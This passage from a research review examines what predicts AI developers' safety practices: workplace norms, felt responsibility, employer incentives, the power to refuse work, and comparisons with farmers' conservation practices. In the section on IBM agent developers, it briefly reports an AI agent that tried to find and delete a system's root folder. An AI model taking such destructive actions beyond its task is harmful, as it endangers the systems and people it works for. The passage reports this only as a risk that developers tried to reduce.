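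The statement's content mostly supports the economist's reading. The signatories stressed the danger under their own names, whereas people who want to escape an obligation can play it down. They also asked for tools that could one day restrict their own employers. In a personal comment, Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally.

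But that reading depends on how much authority a signatory has. The list includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who can influence what their companies release and when. For them, "no company can slow down alone" partly describes their own decisions. They could reply that stopping would only give the lead to a less careful rival, which may be true but is a prediction about the rival. Researchers interviewed for an NPR story by Huo (2026), *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, blamed the leading companies themselves for being too focused on racing.

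Another signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The statement they signed does not commit anyone to change their own work.

The competitive argument is also about the speed of the whole industry, so it has little bearing on many everyday safety practices. An engineer can repeat a safety test or record a known weakness in a model card without an international agreement. If she skips the test because "everyone is racing", she is misapplying a sound argument to a decision she controls.

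A signature doesn't show whether a person makes this mistake. Researchers could find out by comparing signatories with colleagues in similar jobs. If signing makes people feel less obligated, they should carry out fewer of the safety practices within their own control afterwards. The comparison would also need records from before July 2026, because people who sign such statements may already have been more careful.

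### When "not my job" is accurate

An engineer who cannot stop a release is right to say that she cannot prevent the harm it does. Her answer is consistent with norm activation theory, in which people feel obliged to help only if they believe they can. It would be unfair to call this a denial of responsibility, and a campaign to make her feel more responsible would mostly make her feel guilty.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among companies in a supply chain according to each one's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The same criteria work fairly well for individuals. An engineer who fine-tunes another company's model may be unable to access its training data or find out what it contains, so she can hardly be responsible for filtering it. But she does control her own changes to the model, and she may be the only person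 who knows that nobody has repeated the safety tests since.

Many developers have more power than the answers about clients and suppliers imply. In 2022 Tricia Griffin, an ethicist at Maastricht University, interviewed 40 developers around the world and asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system already in use, while somebody investigated a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said no. All of them had been willing to discuss ethics with a researcher, and she could not check their answers. Fewer than half of those she asked thought developers should be able to stop a project themselves. Slightly more thought developers should have a right to raise the matter but leave the decision to others.

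In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin would leave legal responsibility with companies or their chief executives, but she thinks developers have a separate duty to account for their own choices. She recalls a developer who had to balance fairness against safety and settled on a compromise without understanding its implications. The compromise was a moral decision, although nobody had asked the developer to make one.

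Someone who controls a small part of a system can still make a large difference to whether a fault reaches the public. Suppose that five teams handle a model before release, and that each has a 30% chance of catching a dangerous fault if it looks properly. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If every team assumes that another will look, and each one's chance drops to 5%, the combined chance falls to 23%. If one team then looks properly, the combined chance rises to 43%.

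That team adds 20 percentage points when the other four are careless, but only about six when they are careful. So it is reasonable to feel less responsible when others are already checking, as the Singapore residents did about litter, as long as the others really are checking. An engineer can often find out by asking the other teams what they tested.

Researchers who study engineers should measure authority and felt responsibility separately, because an engineer with a low responsibility score may have little influence or may underestimate the influence she has. A conversation about what she could do may change her behaviour if she underestimates her influence, but if she has little, someone has to give her more.

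## What do studies of AI developers find when they test these predictors?

Finding out which beliefs lead engineers to adopt safety practices requires measuring beliefs and practice in the same people. Few researchers have done this with AI developers, and most of those who have measured intentions or relied on developers' accounts of their own work. Expectations at work and felt responsibility are good predictors in these studies, but it is hard to say how much either affects what engineers do.

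### What managers and colleagues expect

The most direct test of norm activation in an AI workforce comes from China. In *A Study of Employees' Responsible Innovation Behavior*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) combined norm activation with the theory of planned behaviour to explain "responsible innovation" by employees of AI firms, which means considering a technology's effects on society while developing it. As the sequence reading of norm activation predicts, employees who were more aware of the consequences felt more responsible, and those who felt more responsible had stronger personal norms. Employees with stronger personal norms were more willing to innovate responsibly and did so more, presumably by their own report.

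But injunctive norms, meaning what employees think other people approve of, had a larger direct effect on behaviour than either personal norms or what colleagues do. In the pooled environmental studies, though, personal norms predicted behaviour better than social norms did. A likely reason for the difference is that a manager's opinion of someone's work affects their pay and promotion, while a neighbour's opinion of their recycling has few consequences for them.

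Lu and colleagues also found that all three kinds of norm affected behaviour directly, as well as through willingness. In Bamberg and Möser's model, personal norms affected behaviour only through intention. The difference may arise because an employee can do what her manager expects without forming an intention of her own.

Expectations also mattered in a study of healthcare AI. Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, surveyed 185 developers, who were 28 years old on average and had spent about two years in the role. In one scenario, a customer finds that the developer's algorithm performs worse on an ethnic minority. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to spend the next month on each of three responses:

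- warning other customers (transparency)
- pausing the software's deployment to gather evidence (fairness)
- designing a marketing strategy around the product's strengths (profit)

Participants also rated how much they valued transparency, fairness and profit, what their company expected, and what their colleagues did. The last two ratings, which measured workplace norms, each correlated at about 0.25 with intention, slightly more than participants' own attitudes (0.20) or values (0.19). In an analysis that adjusted for seniority, employment and years in the role, a developer who gave the highest rating on both norms questions would rate their intention about 23 points higher than one who gave the lowest on both. A developer with the most positive attitude would rate it about 14 points higher than one with the most negative.

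How often developers heard people discuss a subject made little difference. Those who heard about it every day differed from those who never did by only about four points, too little to distinguish from chance. An employer who keeps sending reminders about fairness may therefore achieve less than one whose staff believe the company expects them to act on it.

Smith and colleagues found something similar among product staff, few of whom were engineers. Leadership commitment and organisational principles made some reported practices up to fourteen times more likely.

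People can also misjudge what others expect. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) surveyed computer science students in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents thought only 17% of their field shared a concern about military use of their labour, significantly less than the survey's results suggest. If working engineers make the same mistake, an engineer may keep quiet about a skipped test to fit in with colleagues who would have supported her.

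### Do values separate one developer from another?

Values correlated at 0.19 with developers' intentions in the healthcare study, compared with 0.06 with recycling behaviour in Klöckner's analysis. This may not mean that values matter more for developers than for recycling. Part of the difference is that intentions are easier to predict than behaviour, and there is also a problem with how Tovmasyan and colleagues combined their data.

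Their regressions pooled all three responses, including the marketing strategy. A positive result for values therefore means that people tended to favour whatever they valued, which for some was profit. The pooled figure could be positive even if every developer answered identically. Suppose they all rated fairness at 5 and profit at 3, and their intention to pause the software at 80 out of 100 and to market it at 50. Higher values would then go with stronger intentions across the pooled answers. The same problem affects the figures for attitudes and norms, so an employer could not use them to predict which developers would warn customers about bias.

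The study also measured tension between values by comparing a person's rating of one value with the average of their ratings for the other two. A developer has high "tension" over fairness if she rates it below transparency and profit. Someone who gives all three values the top rating, and so may be badly torn, gets the same score as someone who gives all three the lowest. The measure therefore mostly records which values a person ranks low, and it had no clear relationship with how likely developers said they were to act.

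Tension did help predict which of the three responses participants chose as most beneficial. The effect was small, and the researchers note that it would not pass a stricter statistical test. Developers' views on which response was best were almost unrelated to how likely they said they were to carry it out (a correlation of 0.09), even though they gave both answers about the same scenario in one sitting.

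In an experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues, programmers read a text stating that bias either was or was not their job. Their general outlook had a larger effect than which text they read. On a seven-point scale of intention to correct bias, programmers who were more accepting of inequality scored about 1.3 points lower, averaged over both texts, while the difference between the two texts was 0.64 points.

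Acceptance of inequality probably predicted so well because it closely matches the outcome. Someone who objects to making social groups more equal has an obvious reason not to correct a model that disadvantages one of them. The same score might not help predict whether a programmer would test a chatbot for advice on making poisons.

### Responsibility and control

The same experiment found the strongest link of any study here, between feeling responsible for reducing AI bias and intending to correct it. Participants rated seven statements about responsibility, such as "I feel a personal responsibility for reducing unfair bias in AI", and nine about what they would do to correct it. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of about 0.7, even after the analysis allowed for how capable participants thought programmers were. In the environmental research, the link between responsibility and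 behaviour was weak.

Some of this difference must come from overlap between the questions, since a programmer who agrees that she is responsible for reducing bias can hardly say that she won't try to correct it. The random assignment provides a check. The text about shared responsibility raised felt responsibility by 0.77 points and intention by 0.64, or 0.83 points of intention for each point of responsibility, which is close to the regression's figure of 0.79. We would expect the two figures to be close if responsibility strengthens intention. But they could also be close if each text taught participants which answers the experts would approve of, since that would affect responses to both sets of statements.

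The findings on perceived control conflict. In the Chinese study, employees who felt more able to innovate responsibly were more willing to do so, as the theory of planned behaviour predicts. In the healthcare study, developers who felt more able to act on a value had weaker intentions to do so. That study's abstract describes low control as the obstacle, but its regressions show the opposite. This negative association came from one of the two questions about control, where each additional point on a seven-point scale went with an intention rating 1.7 points lower. The other question had no clear effect.

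Tovmasyan and colleagues suggest that people who feel in control may become complacent and see no need to change. Another possible explanation is that some participants had no job at the time. They tended to feel more control, perhaps because they had no manager to overrule them, and also had weaker intentions. Holding employment constant reduces the correlation between the question about control and intention from −0.14 to about −0.06, and the effect was no longer statistically significant in the analysis that adjusted for employment, seniority and experience. The study therefore doesn't show that giving engineers more authority makes them less careful.

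*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) covers control over one practice, raising a concern. Among software practitioners who said their software had ethical issues, 30 of 121 felt they could rarely or never intervene. Only 61% felt that their opinions on these issues were valued. Even so, just 23 of 122 said they rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues, and women shared them more often than men. Many people evidently speak up without expecting to change the outcome, so counting the concerns raised would overstate engineers' influence.

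### Knowledge, role and experience

In the widest survey of reported practice, *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, 307 of whom had experience developing AI. Their question was looser, about how often respondents considered ethical principles in their work. Of those 307, 24% said always, 45% said often, and only 12% said rarely or never.

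The researchers used LASSO, a statistical method that drops predictors that add little, to find out who considered ethics most often. It kept three of 150 candidates: familiarity with ethical principles, a favourable view of regulation, and familiarity with a US executive order on AI safety. Together they explained 40% of the variation among respondents the researchers had set aside to test the model.

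An engineer can be familiar with a principle without believing that her own model could hurt somebody, and norm activation begins with that belief. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on practitioners, likewise separates awareness of responsible AI from the skills to carry it out and from how much people value it relative to speed or accuracy. The review found that regional regulations and company policies affect awareness, so an engineer's familiarity with a law may reflect where she works as much as her own interests.

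Years of experience made almost no difference to how often respondents considered ethics. More experienced respondents were somewhat more familiar with the principles, but that difference was also not statistically significant after controlling for familiarity with laws and standards. Junior engineers are therefore unlikely to become more attentive to ethics just by gaining experience.

Job role accounted for 15.5% of the variation in how often people considered ethics, but only 2.9% of the variation in how familiar they were with the principles. About 92% of managers considered at least some principles occasionally, compared with 85% of developers and 75% of requirements analysts, who define what a system should do. The figure was also about 92% for security and quality assurance staff, but there were at most 33 of them, and they mostly considered privacy, which someone could do exclusively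 and still truthfully answer "always".

Regional differences were clearest for privacy, which Europeans considered more often than others did, as one would expect given their data protection law. Among requirements analysts, 89% in Europe and 67% in North America put privacy first. Those percentages appear to be eight people out of nine and ten out of fifteen, so they are weak evidence of a regional difference. Across the whole survey, women reported considering ethics about 13% more than men did.

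A question about bias came closer to measuring safety practices. Among developers, 60% said they evaluated their models' results to reduce bias, 44% carried out regular audits and tests, and 28% used algorithms designed to limit bias. Baldwin and colleagues tested whether respondents' mitigation methods predicted other things, such as how often they considered ethics, but not what predicted the use of those methods. Reversing that analysis would show whether people who know the principles also test their models.

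The table gives the main results, first for intentions and then for reported behaviour. Some figures are correlations and others are changes in points on a scale, so they are not all comparable.

| Outcome | Predictor | Study and sample | Size of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to act on a value | Workplace norms | Tovmasyan and colleagues, 185 healthcare AI developers | Correlation of about 0.25 |
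| Intention to act on a value | Attitude; value | Same developers | Correlations of 0.20; 0.19 |
| Intention to act on a value | Perceived control | Same developers | Correlations of −0.10 and −0.14 |
| Intention to correct bias | Felt responsibility | Román Almánzar and colleagues, 263 US programmers | Correlation of about 0.7, allowing for views of programmers' competence |
| Intention to correct bias | Reading that programmers share responsibility | Same programmers | 0.39 standard deviations |
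| Willingness to innovate responsibly | Attitude, norms, perceived control | Lu and colleagues, employees of Chinese AI firms | All positive |
| Reported responsible innovation | Injunctive norms | Same employees | Positive, the strongest direct effect |
| Reported frequency of considering ethics | Familiarity with principles | Baldwin and colleagues, 267 people with AI experience | 0.30 points per point, on five-point scales |
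| Reported frequency of considering ethics | Familiarity with laws and standards | Same respondents | 0.24 points per point |
| Reported frequency of considering ethics | Years of experience | Same respondents | No clear effect |
| Reported sharing of ethical views with senior colleagues | Gender | *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, 122 software practitioners | Women more often than men, a correlation of roughly 0.3 |
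| Observed practice | None tested | None of these studies | – |

### Beliefs and behaviour from one questionnaire

As in the environmental surveys, some of these correlations could come from respondents wanting to look good. If two measures are otherwise unrelated, but a fifth of the variation in each comes from how much respondents want to appear responsible, the measures will correlate at √0.2 × √0.2 = 0.20. The links between values, attitudes and intentions in the healthcare study are about that size.

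The results for workplace norms may be less vulnerable to this, because a developer looks better for saying she values transparency than for saying her company expects it. Still, people often assume that others share their views, so a conscientious developer may overestimate how much her colleagues approve of what she does.

People's explanations of their own behaviour don't establish what causes it. When respondents told Murali Rani and colleagues that their values strongly influenced their work, they were stating a belief about a cause. Testing that belief would require comparing people with different values to see whether they work differently.

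A single survey also cannot establish whether a predictor came before the behaviour it predicts. Baldwin and colleagues found that people with a more favourable view of regulation considered ethics more often. They used each variable to predict the other in separate regressions, but neither regression shows which variable affects the other. The researchers conclude that knowledge of laws and standards drives ethical practice, but an engineer's assigned work may equally explain both. For example, a manager may have asked her to prepare a product for the EU's AI Act, and that task made her consider ethics and taught her the law.

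Schwartz's bone marrow study avoided several of these problems because the appeal came three months after the questionnaire and seemed unrelated to it. A study of engineers could similarly ask about their beliefs in January and then record which of their models went through a safety test before release in the following months. The engineers would need to consent to the use of the test records, but they would not have to remember or describe what they did.

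### When nearly everyone is concerned

Some weaknesses in these surveys make correlations too small. If respondents are all about equally concerned, a study may find only a weak link between concern and practice. Statisticians call this range restriction. Height matters a lot in basketball, but it is less useful for telling professional players apart because nearly all are tall.

Suppose that concern about AI harm and the amount of safety testing people do have a correlation of 0.4 in a wide population, with each measured in standard deviations. Concern then contributes 0.4² = 0.16 of the variance in testing (the square of the standard deviation), and other influences contribute the remaining 0.84. Now suppose that a survey reaches only engineers whose concern varies half as much. The contribution of concern falls to (0.4 × 0.5)² = 0.04, while the other influences stay at 0.84. The correlation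 in the survey is therefore:

0.2 / √(0.04 + 0.84) ≈ 0.21

Concern now explains about 4.5% of the variation in testing instead of 16%, but a one-unit increase in an engineer's concern would lead her to do as much extra testing as before.

The correlation can also be weak when concern is necessary for testing. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 engineers, 900 are concerned about harm, and 300 of those test their models. None of the 100 unconcerned engineers test. The other 600 concerned engineers don't test either, perhaps because they lack time or think testing is somebody else's job. The correlation between concern and testing is only 0.22, and an engineer known to be concerned has a 33% chance of testing, compared with 30% for the whole group. If only half of the engineers were concerned, and a third of those tested, the correlation would be 0.45.

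Studies often find that practitioners widely agree that ethics matters but do little about it. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (2025), for example, reports that practitioners accepted that ethics was important but left it out of their day-to-day work. This could happen because concern is common and something else, such as time or authority, determines who acts, or because concern has no effect at all.

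Researchers should therefore check for range restriction, but not assume it explains every weak result. The programmers studied by Román Almánzar and colleagues differed a good deal in felt responsibility, with a standard deviation of 1.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2 if answers were spread evenly over all seven points. It is also unclear whether people with little concern avoid jobs in AI or whether the most concerned refuse them. The students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job.

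Researchers could check this by asking engineers and a wider population the same questions about concern and comparing the spread of answers. They could also look at what unconcerned engineers do. If many of them test their models anyway, because a manager requires it or the test runs by default, concern is not necessary for adoption. In the example above, a random sample of 300 engineers would include only about 30 who were unconcerned, so a study would have to recruit more of them deliberately.

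## How much depends on the employer rather than on the engineer?

An employer can get engineers who are unconcerned about safety to test their models by refusing to release untested ones. It can also prevent concerned engineers from testing by giving them no time for it. Research on people who build AI in companies deals mostly with such employer influences, and most of it relies on what those people said in interviews.

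### Six years of interviews

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng and colleagues, reviews 161 studies of practitioners that appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were used in 106 of them (with 27 participants on average), surveys in 28, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two. Most of the studies concern older, predictive kinds of machine learning, and the review leaves the leading AI companies to future research.

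Practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI. Up to 2022, studies often found developers who had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some who believed their systems raised no such issues. Later studies describe people in many roles who can explain why these issues matter. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

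In the earlier studies, practitioners tested models for bias because one person pushed for it or because a scandal had broken out. In more recent studies, companies have specialised staff and in-house test procedures, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies still give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also found that practitioners lack the expertise or training to do the work well, and over 100 describe tools and guidelines too general for daily use. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant.

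Greater awareness evidently did not remove the other obstacles, and it may have made people notice them more. But the number of papers that mention a complaint only measures how widespread it is, so it can't be used to estimate how much testing would increase if employers dealt with it. The reviewers were partly assessing their own field, since all nine had written studies that qualified for inclusion, and five worked at Microsoft Research.

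### Work that nobody rewards

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019 who did some work on responsible AI. Eleven did it on top of their official jobs. According to one interviewee, many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Employers most commonly measured people on work that brought in revenue, and those in product teams often had to express their results in clicks or new users. Some companies also rewarded complicated technical solutions whether or not the problem needed them.

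Under such a system, an engineer who spends two weeks discovering that a model fails for older users may have much less to show at her annual review than a colleague who spent the time on a new feature. Rakova and colleagues report that some volunteers risked their career progression by investigating possible bias in models close to release.

The study has no promotion records, so it cannot confirm that volunteering hurt people's chances of promotion. Only four of the 26 participants were in engineering roles. The study also left out people who had already given up on such work, so it may understate how much the lack of reward deters people. Still, eleven people did the work without reward, which is evidence that values matter.

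The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed suggest four ways to win management's support: make the work easier, point to long-term profit and reputation, show that customers want it, or cite the law. Even before a law is in force, it can lead a company to hire staff and write policies. The result may be what legal scholars call symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up procedures that satisfy a regulator and carries on as before. For example, an engineer might complete a risk form for every release without testing anything. Deng and colleagues cite research showing that courts accepted American personnel departments' anti-discrimination procedures as evidence of diligence even where little had changed.

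### Who can refuse

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about it. They also interviewed 21 of the respondents, many of whom worked on AI of some kind.

One engineer's experience comes close to a natural experiment, because he raised concerns on two different projects. When he reported a fault in safety simulations for construction cranes, his colleagues welcomed the report and investigated, since recent accidents had made everyone nervous. On the other project, he objected to a feature that rounded down the coordinates of houses and would have wrongly denied some owners insurance. He suggested marking borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

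Objecting to the crane fault didn't threaten anyone's plans, but the client had ordered the insurance feature. Engineers could do even less when they objected to a company's whole business. One who worked for a payday lender felt he couldn't raise his concern because it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

Refusal sometimes succeeded. An engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients refused to do it and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. Another respondent's company let anyone opt out of military projects, so refusing required no courage.

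People's power depended partly on circumstances unrelated to their values or their employer's policies. One person could afford to leave because he had inherited life insurance money. Another explained that Indian engineers on American work visas who lose a job must find a new one very quickly or leave the country. Two engineers with the same convictions and manager may therefore differ in how much they can risk.

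The participants had concerns and chose to talk about them, so the study cannot show how often refusals succeed. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held for people interested in responsible AI, several groups proposed giving people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, a final veto over a system. Under such a rule, an engineer's savings and visa would matter less, although she would still have to work with the colleagues whose project she had stopped.

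### From principles to rules

Many companies have published principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency. Smith School of Business' *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* summarises a study in which Kelley interviewed 49 people who worked with AI at 24 banks in 11 countries. She concluded that principles alone are not enough, and identified 11 things that can affect whether they are put into practice. These include management support, training, enforcement, measurement and a channel for reporting problems.

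Enforcement, reporting channels and management support each affect a different part of an engineer's decision. With enforcement, she faces consequences for ignoring a principle. A reporting channel lets her raise a concern with someone other than the manager whose deadline she is threatening. Support from management makes it clear which to put first when a principle conflicts with a launch date. Researchers study this in other industries as safety climate, the priority that employees believe management gives to safety.

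Kelley recorded what employees thought would make principles effective, but did not measure whether anybody followed them. She found participants by contacting the banks' AI ethics leaders and asking them to suggest others, so the people she interviewed may have been unusually confident in such programmes. Banks are also used to strict regulation, so enforcement that seems normal there might meet more resistance in a software start-up.

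Harrison, Ajjan and colleagues interviewed managers and executives for *Bridging the gap* and found that companies had put ethical principles for AI into practice less widely than one might expect. This is more convincing coming from managers than from engineers, because managers have reason to claim the opposite.

### Which risks come first at IBM

Engineers who already work on safety still have to decide which risks to tackle. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build AI agents and had tried to reduce the agents' risks. For example, one developer's agent had tried to find and delete a system's root folder, which contains all its files. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. The table shows how many developers raised each consideration, either in the ranking or elsewhere in the interview.

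| Consideration | Developers (of 35) |
|---|---|
| **Reasons to give a risk priority** | |
| It would make the agent worse at its task | 14 |
| It would put users off | 13 |
| It could cause serious failures in live use | 12 |
| It could break a law or regulation | 11 |
| Clients or current business goals made it urgent | 9 |
| **Reasons to hold back** | |
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| The risk lay with another team or outside their role | 15 |
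| Safeguards would make the agent less capable | 12 |
| Other business priorities | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

Commercial interest often favoured safety. Developers worked on leaks of personal data partly because clients worried about them. They gave less attention to harms that didn't threaten sales, such as people losing their jobs to an AI agent. An employer's business may therefore influence which harms engineers work on as much as it influences how hard they work on them.

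A developer can make an agent safer by limiting its tools or requiring a person to approve its actions, but either change removes some of the independence customers are paying for. Team boundaries also made safety work harder. One developer's team had to work around a security flaw in a tool their agent relied on, because the team that owned the tool did not consider the flaw a priority. Another developer called himself "the tech guy" and left regulatory questions to the organisation.

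The number of people who mentioned an influence doesn't show how strong it was. Twice as many people mentioned engineering work as mentioned the law, but a clear legal ban could settle a question so firmly that nobody would think of it as a trade-off. The interviewer worked at IBM Research at the time, which may have made developers more guarded. All 35 developers had already worked on risks, so the interviews provide little evidence about developers who ignore them.

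### Shared purpose, different practice

If values largely determined practice, people with the same moral purpose should build similar protections. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern AI systems used against human trafficking, a field where almost everyone shares such a purpose. The interviews took place between October 2025 and February 2026.

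One participant's organisation had built a chatbot for possible trafficking victims. Its designers assumed that an abuser could be looking over the user's shoulder, so the chatbot has no accounts, does not collect IP addresses, resets after two hours of inactivity and includes a quick-exit button. Another participant, who investigates trafficking through the dark web, thought that protecting data at all costs hindered the cause, and combined as much personal information as possible to find victims. Do-Ngoc and Carmel trace the difference to professional settings, since people who support victims worry about exposing them, while investigators worry about failing to find them.

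Setting did not explain everything, though. A third participant, who had an academic background and had worked in several professions, also built tools for police and border agencies. But this participant thought that identifying individuals made a system far more dangerous, and accepted that protecting human rights could mean weaker investigations. The participant also developed a different way of assessing victims' vulnerability, which few people adopted. Personal history influenced what the participant proposed, but the organisations had more influence over what was used.

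The study also describes a participant whose circumstances appear to have changed their motivation. The participant was developing a tool to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people it would affect, but the fellowship funding the work provided neither the resources nor the mandate to do so. The participant later lost motivation. A researcher surveying them at that point would have found low motivation and an unfinished tool, and might have concluded that the tool was unfinished because the participant lacked motivation.

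### Speaking up

Raising a concern takes little time and usually needs nobody's permission, so it ought to depend on the engineer more than most safety practices do. But engineers may face consequences afterwards. In the study by Widder and colleagues, an interviewee who worked on software for the aid sector raised an ethical concern. The director replied that a contract ruled out dismissal, but that the interviewee's career in the sector was more or less over. Other participants feared bad references, and several described anxiety or depression.

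Hostile managers deter people from raising objections, but friendly managers could too. Some respondents found it harder to object because they liked their boss. One interviewee said working remotely had helped him speak up because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion.

Prominent dismissals may discourage people who never met those involved from raising concerns. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) describes how Google fired the researcher Timnit Gebru while she was trying to publish a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models. It also mentions that Microsoft laid off one of its AI ethics teams and defended the decision by saying that individual staff now worked within product teams. The Microsoft case shows that such jobs can be insecure, but it is not evidence that the company punished anyone for speaking. Individual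 cases also don't show how likely retaliation is. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how many people raised concerns and what happened to all of them, including those whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

In a 2024 survey of 421 software developers by researchers in Oslo, more than half had at some point regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Some of them may have objected at the time. Most of the practitioners in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* shared their views with senior colleagues at least sometimes.

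The law and the employment contract can affect how risky it is for an engineer to speak up. A non-disparagement clause forbids a current or former employee to criticise the company. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, but the employee often has to be reporting a breach of the law, or something they reasonably believe to be one. An engineer who reports that her company skipped a safety test may therefore be unprotected if no law required the test. Some of the research that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommends giving practitioners a way to take concerns outside the company when internal channels fail, but it is still unclear how charities, journalists or other outsiders could support this.

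### Engineers choose their employers, and change them

Engineers choose where to work, so the employer is not a fully separate influence. Participants in the study by Widder and colleagues turned down job offers on ethical grounds, withdrew from interviews and questioned employers about their projects. One considered moving to another state because so many local jobs involved defence contracts. If careful engineers tend to join careful companies, comparing companies will overstate the employer's effect on safety practices.

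Suppose that 60% of concerned engineers and 20% of unconcerned ones test every model, wherever they work. If three quarters of a company's engineers are concerned, 50% of its engineers will test every model, compared with 30% at a company where only a quarter are concerned. The companies differ by 20 percentage points even though neither has changed any engineer's behavior.

Sorting of this kind is probably limited. The students in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* gave ethics little weight in choosing a job. More than half of the developers in the Oslo survey regretted a project at a company where they still worked, although the survey could not count colleagues who had already left because of such a project. Experience also ties people to an industry. One developer who had worked on military simulations found that the most interested employers were companies that made similar products.

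Resigning or refusing work has mixed effects. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. In another case, a developer refused a contract and the company hired someone else. The developer felt it might have been more ethical to accept the contract and do the work badly. Resigning also leaves the company with one fewer person who would have objected the next time.

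The best evidence that individual values matter comes from employees who pressed their employers to act. In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, management created a full-time responsible AI team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to be deployed. In a few others, employees campaigned until responsible AI became a priority for the whole company. One participant took screenshots of harmful results and sent them to influential colleagues. Several people said that others listened to their concerns because of their seniority.

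A few people's convictions can become a routine that hundreds of colleagues follow without sharing them. If one engineer persuades her company to run a bias test on every new model, a survey five years later may find no connection between engineers' values and whether they test, because everybody does. The practice would not exist without her, but surveys of current staff will tend to miss her influence, particularly if she has since left.

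### Why interviews can't settle the proportions

Interviews are a good way to learn how an influence works. They can reveal that an engineer kept quiet because of his visa, or that volunteers didn't know where to put their work on an evaluation form, which a correlation would not show. They are a much worse way to measure how strong each influence is.

Most of these studies recruited people who already cared about ethics or worked on it. Because the participants differed little in how much they cared, the studies miss much of the influence of concern, and the obstacles they do find come mostly from the employer. People also find it easier to tell an interviewer that they had no time than that they didn't care. Both problems may make the employer look more important than it is.

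There may be no single proportion of safety practice that depends on the employer. In the invented figures below, an engineer is likely to test regularly only if she is concerned about safety and has enough time and authority.

| | Little time or authority | Enough time and authority |
|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned engineers who test | 5% | 10% |
| Concerned engineers who test | 10% | 60% |

Having time and authority raises testing by 50 percentage points among engineers who are concerned about safety, but by only five among those who aren't. Likewise, concern raises testing by 50 points where engineers have time and authority, and by five where they don't. A researcher who interviewed concerned engineers at overstretched companies would therefore conclude that nearly everything depends on the employer, while one who studied a well-staffed company with a mixture of attitudes would conclude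 that nearly everything depends on the engineer.

The interviews suggest that many people who want to do this work do less of it because they lack time, reward or authority. They don't show that people who don't want to test would do much testing if they had these things. An employer would probably have to require those people to test, or automate the tests.

One way to separate the employer's influence from the engineer's is to study engineers who change jobs. Economists use the same approach to estimate how much of a person's pay depends on the company. If an engineer who tested every model stops after moving to a company where few people test, the employer probably matters a great deal, whereas if she continues, her own habits and convictions probably do. The comparison would need many moves both to and from companies where testing is common, because someone who has just become more worried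 about AI may also choose a more careful employer.

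## What has changed professional practice in conservation?

Researchers, companies and governments have tried information, monitoring, targets, rewards and compulsory rules to change how people work when their decisions affect wildlife, soil, water or the climate. For airline captains and shrimp fishers, there are records of what they did, which studies of AI developers almost always lack.

These workers differ in whether they pay for a new practice themselves. A farmer or a shrimper can usually change a practice without asking a manager, but has to pay for it. An airline captain has similar authority, but the company pays for the fuel.

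### Which farmers protect their soil and water

American farmers decide for themselves whether to adopt most conservation practices, such as planting cover crops to hold the soil between harvests or testing the soil before spreading fertiliser. Much of the benefit goes to people who use the water downstream.

Prokopy, Floress and colleagues (2019), in *Adoption of agricultural conservation practices in the United States*, reviewed 93 studies from 1982 to 2017. They included only studies of whether farmers had adopted a practice, not just whether they were willing to. Prokopy's 2008 review covered 55 studies and found very few consistent predictors of adoption. The most frequent were education, income, capital, farm size, access to information, social networks and a favourable attitude to the environment.

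The larger review reached much the same result. Of 5,417 tests of whether a factor predicted adoption, 76% found no statistically significant link, 17% found a positive one and 7% a negative one. The reviewers also checked the direction of each estimate, significant or not. If a factor made no difference, about half its estimates should be above zero.

| Factor | Tests | Significantly positive | Significantly negative | Estimates above zero |
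|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness that farming affects the environment | 249 | 11% | 7% | 52% |
| Favourable attitude to the environment | 105 | 10% | 1% | 61% |
| Seeing oneself as a steward, innovator or leader | 103 | 24% | 2% | 67% |
| Favourable attitude to the particular practice or programme | 378 | 26% | 11% | 63% |
| Knowing about the practice or programme | 58 | 22% | 3% | 79% |
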